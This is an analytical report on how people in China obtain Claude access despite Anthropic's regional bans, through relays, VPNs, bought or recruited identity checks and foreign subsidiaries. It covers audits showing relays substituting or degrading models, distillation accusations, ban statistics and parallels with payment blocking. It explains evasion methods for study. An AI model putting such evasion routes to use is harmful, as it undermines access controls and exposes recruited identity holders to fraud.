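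The relay can also save money by delivering less than it promised. A customer who pays for Claude Opus, the expensive model, may receive answers from a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one. The customer may also pay in full for more tokens. Anthropic charges very little for text it has recently processed for the same account, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount. A customer can therefore pay 10% of the official price per token but a good deal more than 10% of the official price for a finished task.

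Some Chinese developers believe that relays make their real profit from customers' data. A relay can store every prompt and answer that passes through it, and records of Claude solving real programming problems would be useful for training another model. If relays sell these records, a laboratory could obtain Claude's outputs without opening an account. But Qian found no verification that relays systematically sell records, or of who the buyers might be. Collections of Claude's outputs do circulate on Hugging Face without a clear source.

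The 10% figure does not apply to every relay. The three services tested in *Real Money, Fake Models* mostly charged between 0.6 and 1.1 times the official price in December 2025, though one charged seven times the official price for a Google model. That study covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, whereas the very low prices are for Claude in 2026. Cheap access evidently exists, but buyers may have to use an unusually doubtful source to get it.

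The ban may well leave users with a worse deal even when a relay charges less than the API rate. The proper comparison is with the $200 subscription, which a developer in Shanghai could buy directly if there were no ban, at the same low cost per token and with no middleman or risk of a substituted model. The relays' low prices do rule out the simple version of deterrence, in which a casual user sees a high price and gives up. The remaining drawbacks are interrupted service, exposed data and worse answers, which are harder to see before purchase.

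### What the buyers received

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tried to measure the last of these problems in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They first looked for relays in the code of papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 papers whose public code called a language-model API, 21 used at least one relay. They then searched other code on GitHub for the same web addresses, which led them to 17 services and 187 papers. Of these papers, 116 had appeared in peer-reviewed conferences or journals, and most of the authors worked in places such as China where suppliers restrict access.

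Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Sixteen of the 17 took Alipay or WeChat payments, and three accepted the cryptocurrency USDT. Four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers then tested three of the 17 services in depth. They chose popular services that each offered the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). The results apply only to those three services, although Qian and some others wrongly state that the audit covered all 17.

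The main test, a kind of fingerprinting, sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. An endpoint fails if its answers most resemble those of a model other than the one advertised. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed. In trials with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the model they advertised. At that rate, about one of the 24 would have failed if all of them had served the advertised model.

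A failed test does not always mean that the buyer got a worse model. Four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Another four concerned DeepSeek's models, which a Chinese customer has no need to buy through a relay. In the other three, an American model appeared to have been swapped for a much smaller one with open weights. Two of these endpoints were sold as GPT-5 but most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which is implausibly good for such a small model. The service may have been running something more capable that was missing from the database.

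Direct performance tests gave clearer evidence of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each of the three relays, even though all three endpoints had passed the fingerprint test. The researchers suspect that the relays were using the right model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. Across the medical and legal tests, the three services scored an average of about 15 to 17 percentage points below the official API, mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On science and mathematics, one service came within 3 points of the official API.

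Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, though a sample of 24 endpoints is too small to rule out a modest one. Buyers who cannot judge the model or the seller have little reason to pay extra for an honest relay, so honest relays struggle to cover their costs.

The ban thus leaves the people it pushes towards relays with poor service, but many of them won't know it, which limits its effect as a deterrent. Some published research presumably credits GPT or Gemini with results that came from another model or a degraded version. Organisations that can run their own tests are best placed to notice, and these include the laboratories that the suppliers most want to exclude.

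### The distillation campaigns

The case that the bans failed to stop such laboratories rests largely on accusations by Anthropic and the American government, which both have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February 2026 announcement of its accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Its logs are private, so outsiders cannot check its count of 16 million exchanges.

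Anthropic attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total. But the number of exchanges is not a good guide to their value. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which can provide the reward signal for training another model, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax focused on programming and using software tools. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis and computer vision.

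Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and in some cases from what other firms had seen on their own platforms. For Moonshot, the account data matched the public profiles of senior staff. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month, with Google citing one that used 100,000 queries. Reports from three companies are stronger evidence than a report from one, but all three sell competing models.

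None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the announcement. In a June letter, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had run an even larger campaign. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's figures as about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

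On 8 September, three American agencies made a broader accusation in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies reached the models through official APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and transfer stations. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, so the flat fee that makes relays cheap seems to have helped these companies too.

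The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it contributed to the finished models. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in the first stage of training a large model, though they could matter a great deal in the later stages that teach it to reason or write code.

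Some details of the advisory also call for caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek might have used them to train later versions of its models, but the stated dates still do not fit. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. This is an open-weight OpenAI model, so using it did not require getting around a country ban.

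The most striking claim is that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Officials had made a similar charge in July, but Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought it lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total when that article appeared on 23 July. Moonshot could have collected useful data in that time, but the short window makes it less likely that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5.

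China's government rejected the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. It also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard.

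Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. Fortune (2026) compared that complaint with the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to whether the distillation campaigns took place.

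American officials differ in emphasis about how much a laboratory gains from distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, a ban that some users evade could still slow a competitor, provided the supplier keeps getting better at detecting evasion.

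Judging the bans requires knowing only whether Chinese laboratories got access to the restricted models, not how much distillation improved their own. They probably did get access. Anyone in China with a WeChat account can apparently buy access to Claude, and it would be surprising if well-funded AI companies could not.

The timing of the alleged Alibaba campaign is especially discouraging for Anthropic. By late April 2026, its ban on Chinese-owned companies had been in force for seven months, and it had announced new detection systems and begun asking some users for identity documents. The campaign it then reported was nearly twice the size of the previous three combined. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but the average use per account suggests why detection is difficult. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26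 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send.

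## Can a service tell where its users are and who they are?

A supplier has to infer a user's location and employer from signals such as an internet address or a passport, and a genuine signal can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If a developer in Shanghai connects through a server in Singapore, her requests do arrive from a Singapore address. If she buys from a relay there, the phone number, bank card and passport behind the account may also be genuine, but they belong to somebody else.

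### What each check observes

| Check | What it observes | Whom it misses | Whom it may wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The country where the connection appears to start | VPN users and relay customers | Travellers, or people whose address a database misplaces |
| VPN detection | Whether the address belongs to a known VPN or data centre | People whose traffic leaves through an ordinary home connection | People who use a VPN for work or privacy |
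| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People using somebody else's number | Migrants who kept their old number |
| Card country | The country of the bank that issued the card | Holders of foreign cards, and customers who pay a relay instead | Migrants who kept their old bank |
| Device location | A position worked out from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | Altered devices, and people who have someone else act for them | People near a border or with a poor signal |
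| Identity document and live selfie | Who was present at the check, and usually their nationality | Anyone who uses the account afterwards | People without valid documents, or whose photo the system cannot match |
| Company ownership | Who owns a corporate customer | Employees with personal accounts, and concealed owners | Permitted companies with complicated shareholdings |

Device location is the best of these checks for finding out where someone is, but it needs software on the person's own phone or computer. API requests often come from a server, so the supplier would learn the server's location but nothing about the people using it. An identity document is better evidence of who someone is, but only at the moment of the check.

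### Streaming, sports betting and Polymarket

Streaming services buy the rights to films country by country. For years Netflix did little about subscribers who used VPNs to watch another country's catalogue. These subscribers paid Netflix the same fees as everyone else, but the cost fell on studios that had sold the same film to another broadcaster. Emails stolen from Sony Pictures in 2014 show that the studio pressed Netflix for stricter checks. Netflix depended on such studios for much of its catalogue, and in January 2016 it announced that it would block VPNs.

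Netflix has never blocked VPNs completely, because VPN companies keep finding new addresses. It has also reportedly mistaken ordinary households for VPN users because their addresses resembled those of VPNs. Netflix can tolerate such mistakes fairly easily, since it usually lets suspected VPN users keep their accounts and shows them only the programmes it is allowed to offer everywhere.

Licensed American sportsbooks need to locate customers much more precisely. A state licence generally covers bets from people who are physically inside that state, so a sportsbook in New Jersey has to know which side of the Hudson River a customer is on. An internet address can't establish this reliably, so firms such as GeoComply supply software that reads the device's position, looks for signs of tampering and repeats the check while the customer keeps betting. A sportsbook that neglects these checks could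 lose its licence.

These checks make mistakes too. When New Jersey opened its online casinos in 2013, the software turned away some players who were inside the state. Counts of blocked bets don't show how often this happens, because a blocked customer may be in New York or may be in New Jersey with a poor signal. The counts also leave out everyone who successfully fakes a location, since the sportsbook records them as local customers.

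The legal rule also helps the sportsbooks, because a New Yorker may cross the river and bet lawfully in New Jersey, so they don't have to establish where she lives or who employs her. If she asks a friend in New Jersey to bet for her, she has to trust him with the winnings, so it is hard to turn such favours into a large business.

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. In January 2022 it settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, which had found it was offering them without the required registration. Polymarket then geoblocked Americans from trading. But its international site let people trade from a crypto wallet without an identity check, and journalists found Americans who had used VPNs to get around the block. The FBI searched the home of its chief executive, Shayne Coplan,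 in November 2024, reportedly as part of an investigation into American use. The investigation ended in 2025 without charges, so it does not establish how many Americans were trading or whether Polymarket wanted them to.

Polymarket returned to the US market lawfully by buying an exchange that already held a CFTC licence. The regulator cleared it in late 2025, and it began admitting Americans to a separate service that verifies their identity.

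Polymarket could have checked users more closely before then, because identity checks and device-location software were on sale throughout. Netflix and Polymarket both became stricter when a studio or regulator gave them a reason to. Binance also followed its incentives when it kept valuable American customers despite an official block.

But incentives do not explain everything. Netflix has had good reason to stop VPNs since 2016 and still has not stopped them all. A motivated operator will buy better checks, but they work best when the customer has to be present in person and cannot easily resell the service. Both conditions largely hold for a sportsbook, but neither holds for an API supplier.

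### Anthropic's incentives and its identity checks

Anthropic chose to exclude Chinese customers, but it earns money from those it fails to detect. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans, converts this to between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation and does not identify the customers, so it does not show how much of the money came from China.

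Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September 2026 and warned investors that this could slow its growth, so it is evidently willing to give up some revenue. But it has no regulator that, like a gambling regulator, inspects its checks and can close the business if they are poor.

The identity checks began in April 2026 and apply only to some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects the documents and images. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

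A passport can supply the nationality data that Anthropic lacked during the June shutdown, but Anthropic's ordinary rules are about location and ownership. If Anthropic rejected all Chinese passports, it would block Chinese engineers in Berlin whom its rules allow and still admit a Singaporean engineer living in Shanghai whom they exclude.

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic accepts Chinese passports. Chongluadao's *How users in China are constantly circumventing Anthropic's geographical restrictions* (2026), a retelling of a WIRED article, reports that Anthropic refuses documents from unsupported countries. On its own page, Anthropic says it accepts documents from "most countries" but doesn't list the exceptions. In November, some users told EconoTimes that they had passed with Chinese passports and kept their accounts. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second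 review on 12 November. Anthropic may have used other evidence in that review, so the closure does not prove that the passport was the reason.

The checks also created demand for accounts that had already passed them. Ngo Minh Hieu, a cybercrime investigator quoted by Chongluadao, saw Chinese-language channels on the messaging service Telegram start advertising such accounts within months. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete checks in person, though the claim rests partly on informal conversations. These recruits may suffer most, because a buyer can reuse their documents and faces to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

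Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. Persona records the geometry of the user's face, which is biometric data, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic promises not to train models on this information and says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems, although its staff can view them through Persona when reviewing an appeal. These limits reduce the risk, but a theft from Persona would still expose users' passports and their faces, which they can't change.

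### Chinese companies with foreign accounts

When the checks began, Osawa wrote in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that large Chinese technology companies and start-ups were getting around Anthropic's restrictions, but that this might soon change. Less than three months later, the Financial Times described how some of the largest companies were still getting around them.

Ant, the Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic had written its ownership rule to close this loophole. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions rather than providing access itself, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to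 Claude*. Checking corporate ownership would not have revealed this, because each engineer appeared to be a private customer.

Some companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. This reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. In these cases the cloud company deals directly with the customer, so Anthropic has to rely partly on the cloud company's checks.

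Anthropic responded by looking for contradictions between an account's details and its use, such as a computer set to a Chinese time zone. In September it suspended the Claude accounts of many customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in Greater China, according to unnamed sources in 雷峰网's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*. The report also says that Anthropic identified some Singapore accounts because people used them on a Sunday when people in China, but not Singapore, had to work to make up for a public holiday. Such clues are easy to misread, since a Singaporean company may have Chinese clients or work on Sundays.

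The cloud companies' incentives also matter. Their sales staff in China had previously asked people in Africa and the Americas to help open overseas accounts, according to 雷峰网, and the suspensions could cost the two companies hundreds of millions of dollars. If this is right, some of the people best placed to report a customer's true location were paid to sell to that customer.

### Should the law require clouds to know their customers?

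In January 2021, before ChatGPT existed, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for providers to also report foreign customers who train large models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements, which would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, leaving his own 2021 order in place.

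The Remote Access Security Act could also make such checks necessary, because a supplier can hardly obey a licence requirement without knowing who its customers are. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told Fortune that the alleged Alibaba campaign was just the kind of access he had been trying to prevent. The November 2026 rule on remote computing power creates a similar need for checks at data centres that serve Chinese companies.

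Anthropic's experience suggests that a legal duty backed by penalties could give a cloud provider more reason to question a Singapore subsidiary with hundreds of users in Hangzhou, and give the provider's sales team less reason to help disguise those users. But verifying the company that rents a server does not identify everyone who sends requests through it, so a relay with a properly registered owner could still pass the check.

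### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts every six months, along with the appeals it receives and grants.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

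Bans rose nearly eightfold in early 2026, but the totals cover all kinds of violation, including spam and fraud, so the rise is not necessarily a crackdown on barred regions. In describing the count, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, whereas Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its regional policy. Some of the increase between the first two periods may therefore come from counting more kinds of ban.

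凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) treats the low success rate of appeals as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one, but an unsuccessful appeal may come from someone who did break the rules. The rise in the success rate from 3.3% to 10.6% is more worrying because it suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned accounts faster, although it may also have become more lenient on appeal.

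The true number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000, since many people never appeal. Applying the 10.6% rate to all 11.4 million bans would give about 1.2 million, which is probably far too high because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Some successful appeals also reversed correct bans. 袁 describes Chinese users who share appeal letters with false explanations, some of which appear to have worked.

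Individual stories suggest that detection is uneven. One person who had been a user for more than a year was careful to hide that he was in China, but lost his account because Anthropic's system judged him to be under 18. Another user kept three accounts despite making no effort to hide and having a computer set to Shanghai time. These stories cannot establish an error rate, because people are more likely to post about a surprising ban than an ordinary one.

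Complaints increased again around the start of October, including from Russia, where Anthropic also does not offer Claude. Jin (2026) noted in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* that the company had announced no change of policy. Chinese users began circulating the 11.4 million figure around then, but it covers the period to June, so it does not show how many people lost accounts in October.

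Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Anthropic reported in October that its new system for detecting distillation wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to 袁. If 1,000 of every 10 million requests were distillation, a system with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 legitimate requests and at most 1,000 distillation requests. Anthropic therefore has good reason to look for persistent behaviour before closing an account. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began.

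### What does a ban cost a relay?

A relay can replace a banned account, but it has to pay for the replacement. How much this adds to its prices depends on how much use it gets from each account before the ban. The following calculation uses illustrative inputs, not measured prices for Claude accounts.

Suppose that a verified identity costs $30. Qian gives this as the upper price for iris scans on an earlier black market, around the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. The relay also pays for the same $200 subscription as in the earlier example, whose $2,000 worth of monthly use comes to about $67 a day. If the relay gets no refund after a ban, its cost for each dollar's worth of use is

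(identity + subscription) ÷ (daily use × days before the ban).

The table compares this allowance with a tighter cap of $500 a month, assuming that the relay spreads its use evenly.

| Days before the ban | Identity cost per $1 of use, $2,000 cap | Total cost per $1, $2,000 cap | Identity cost per $1 of use, $500 cap | Total cost per $1, $500 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0.015 | $0.115 | $0.06 | $0.46 |
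| 10 | $0.045 | $0.345 | $0.18 | $1.38 |
| 3 | $0.15 | $1.15 | $0.60 | $4.60 |
| 1 | $0.45 | $3.45 | $1.80 | $13.80 |

With the larger allowance, a relay that charges the common rate of about 14 cents breaks even only if each account lasts around 25 days. If accounts are banned after three days, the relay's cost exceeds the official API price. Relays that keep selling at 14 cents must therefore have accounts that last for weeks or save money another way, such as by using stolen cards or substituting cheaper models.

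Most of the relay's cost comes from the lost subscription, not the identity. If Anthropic refunded the unused part of the fee, an account banned after three days would cost the relay only 25 cents per dollar of use. 袁 describes one user who got an automatic refund when a new account was banned after a minute. Ending refunds would hurt relays more than a moderate rise in the price of identities would, but it would also take money from people Anthropic banned by mistake.

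Cutting the cap to a quarter affects these costs as much as banning accounts four times as fast. But a lower cap also restricts every honest programmer who uses Claude heavily, while faster detection affects only the accounts that Anthropic flags. Faster detection is therefore preferable, provided it does not lead to many more wrongful bans.

A laboratory that wants training data can pay much more than a relay's ordinary customers. If each of the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had needed a new $30 identity, the identities would have cost $750,000, or about 2.6 cents per exchange, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford.

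## Did cutting off payments hold?

Payment restrictions have badly damaged some online trades, mainly where sellers relied on Western credit card payments and an opponent pursued every new account the sellers opened. The restrictions made offshore gambling less convenient but didn't end it. They can do much less against relay services in China, whose customers mostly pay through Chinese apps.

### How a bank blocks a card payment

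Suppose a woman in Ohio deposits $100 at an offshore casino by card. The casino sends her card number and the amount to its own bank, which uses a card network such as Visa to ask the bank that issued her card for approval. Her bank can see which bank is asking, the country, the amount and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it about a day later, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012).

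Her bank can automatically refuse every payment that carries the gambling code. The casino's bank can close the casino's account, which stops card payments from all customers until the casino finds another bank. The card network can pressure the casino's bank. According to Krebs on Security (2012), Visa's and Mastercard's contracts forbid merchants from selling anything illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the merchant's bank must contest it, stop the sales or face rising fines.

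Her bank's automatic block relies on a code that the casino's side chooses, so it fails if they code the deposit as groceries. Some third-party processors, which take payments for many merchants, launder a risky merchant's sales through an account opened for a different business. An electronic wallet can also hide the casino, because the bank sees only a transfer to the wallet company.

Closing the casino's account avoids the problem of false codes, but investigators first have to find out which bank holds it. They usually make a test purchase and ask the card issuer where the money went.

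### Gambling payments in the United States and Norway

By the time Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in September 2006, many American card issuers already refused payments coded as gambling. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for an unlawful online bet. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules obliging payment firms to have policies "reasonably designed" to stop such payments. It did not punish players, and it left other federal and state laws to define which bets were unlawful.

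Regulators issued the final rules in November 2008, and banks had until June 2010 to comply. A card issuer can meet its duty by refusing payments coded as gambling, and a bank that takes on a business customer has to consider whether the customer runs an online casino. For bank transfers and cheques, the duties fall mainly on the gambling company's bank, and an offshore company's bank is usually abroad. The regulators declined to draw up a list of unlawful gambling businesses, so each bank had to judge for itself.

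Banks had good reason to refuse doubtful payments, because the Act protects a bank that blocks a lawful payment by reasonable mistake. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many card issuers refused deposits to them too.

The biggest departures came long before the bank rules. PartyGaming, 888 and Sportingbet, all listed on the London stock exchange, stopped taking American bets or sold their American businesses within weeks of the Act passing. The privately owned PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker stayed in the American market. Payment difficulties can hardly explain this split, because both groups dealt with the same banks. The listed companies had more to lose from the threat of prosecution, so their departure is better evidence that operator liability works than that payment blocking does.

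Many players changed sites. PartyGaming had run the largest poker site before the Act, but PokerStars soon overtook it. Depositing money became harder in January 2007, when the electronic wallet Neteller left the American market after its two founders were arrested.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of young people are one of the few measurements of play before and after the Act. In these surveys, online gambling among college-age men fell in the year after the Act but had risen again by 2010. The fall came before the bank rules existed, and the recovery came at about the time they took effect, so the loss of the listed operators and Neteller is a more likely cause of the fall than blocking by card issuers. Even that explanation is tentative, because the surveys cover one age group and lack a comparison with young men whom the Act did not affect.

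The operators that stayed also found ways to take deposits. Payment processors disguised the deposits as purchases from sham online shops, according to a 2011 indictment of eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker.

In June 2010, Norway introduced its own ban on gambling payments, which forbids banks and other payment firms to handle stakes or winnings from gambling that Norway has not authorized. Norway reserves most gambling for two companies, so Norwegian banks, unlike American ones, rarely have to consider whether a foreign casino might be lawful. But Norwegian banks also relied on the merchant category code at first, and wallets and other intermediaries weakened the ban.

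In a 2016–17 white paper, the Norwegian government accepted that operators could get around the payment ban and proposed to strengthen it. The regulator has since ordered banks to refuse transactions with named companies and accounts. This works even if a payment carries a false merchant code, but the regulator has to keep finding the companies and accounts that replace the ones it has named.

Official assessments in Norway suggest that the payment ban made foreign gambling less convenient but left it available. Any later decline in foreign gambling is hard to attribute to the ban, because Norway also restricted advertising, threatened operators with daily fines and, in 2025, began blocking websites.

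### Counterfeit medicines and software

The evidence is much better for shops that sold counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines, because researchers bought from them and traced the payments. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They identified the sales organisations behind the advertised shops and obtained bank records for 76 of their own purchases. Only 13 banks had processed them.

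The researchers then found that three banks served the organisations advertised in over 95% of the spam. The banks' share of sales may have been different. The estimate assumes that each organisation used the same bank for all its shops, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

The small number of banks mattered because sellers could not easily replace them. Sellers could replace a domain name for about a dollar and rent basic hosting for about $30 a month, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. When the researchers made purchases over the next four months, they found that many sellers had changed banks, but they saw only one bank that was not already on their list.

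Losing an account can also cost a seller a lot of money. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller with card sales of $1 million a month could have about $600,000 held back, and might lose all of it after a complaint alleging criminal activity.

In 2011 nobody had tested whether closing these accounts would work. McCoy and colleagues tested it over about two years by following 25 organisations that sold medicines and 15 that sold software. The researchers attempted 676 orders and completed 429, with payments passing through 30 banks.

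Visa tightened its rules for risky merchants in June 2011. That November, a large software company (Microsoft, according to slides by Savage (2013)) began a campaign of complaints against counterfeiters. Owners of medicine brands complained too. Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same organisation. They compared these results with what happened after accounts disappeared without a known complaint.

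| Result of later orders | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next purchase through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next purchase through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced most medicine sellers to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but this comparison is based on only six of 16 accounts. A failed order is also an imperfect sign that a seller has closed, since some sellers had learned to recognise the researchers and refuse their orders.

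The sellers' messages are more convincing evidence that the software trade collapsed. In November 2011 one organisation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistence. The software company pursued every seller and every replacement account, so any bank that accepted one of these merchants could expect trouble. The medicine trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less complete.

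The software campaign still had a gap, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand. Two organisations removed the complaining company's products, kept their banks, and continued to sell counterfeits of other companies' software.

Visa's stricter rules also encouraged false coding. In 2010, close to 90% of the medicine purchases carried a correct merchant category code. After Visa classified those codes as high risk, almost half of the purchases over eight months carried a false code, rising to nearly 70% in the last two months. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Any law that relies on banks to block payments by code has the same serious weakness, because it gives merchants a reason to use false codes.

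Sellers also tried to keep investigators from making test purchases. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a driving licence. McCoy (2016) later described processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators. But these precautions also deterred real customers. After one medicine seller began asking for photo ID, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

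Sellers that lost card payments tried alternatives such as bank transfers, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, mostly without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that when vDOS, a site that sold attacks on other websites, lost PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. The study followed actual customers through the site's leaked database, but its data end in July 2016, and crypto has become easier to buy and spend since then.

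### When the business is lawful

The pressure from payment firms that closed counterfeit shops also works on businesses that have broken no law. In spring 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating AI models, tightened its rules on sexual content under such pressure. Many of its models are small additions to open-weight image generators, made to produce a particular style, character or person. That May, Civitai also banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws as well as its payment partners.

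Civitai's card processor stopped serving it that month anyway, because the site would not remove all adult content. The site stayed open and took crypto and other forms of payment. Without a court order, private payment firms had helped change which published models people could easily find. Many of the models survived because users copied them to Hugging Face.

It can be hard to tell who made such a decision. In July 2025, two online game shops restricted adult games, and both cited their payment processors. Steam removed some of the games, and Itch.io hid adult games from its search results. Steam's owner, Valve, said the processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Mastercard replied it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. A developer whose game was removed or hidden therefore had no obvious place to appeal.

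The complaints procedure gives merchants little protection either. The merchant's bank can contest a complaint, but doing so risks a fine over one small customer. Closing the account is often cheaper, even if the complaint is weak.

Card networks can defend cutting off sellers on the grounds that a private company may generally choose its customers, and few people object when a bank drops a seller of fake medicine. Courts are also slow, and a counterfeiter can change its name before a case begins. These arguments are strongest where the law already forbids the sale, as it did for most of the counterfeit goods, and weaker where officials use payment firms to suppress something they could not lawfully ban themselves.

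Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified-ads site that carried adult ads, and both did. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an American appeals court held that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening the companies, and ordered him to stop. The ruling applies only to pressure from officials, so it would not help a merchant that Visa dropped on its own initiative.

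An American attempt to use card networks against relays would raise the same issue. If Visa closed a relay's account for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, it would be enforcing a private contract, unless the relay had also broken a law. Relays generally break Chinese law by operating without registration, but it would be odd for Anthropic to rely on Chinese censorship rules to complain about people selling Claude.

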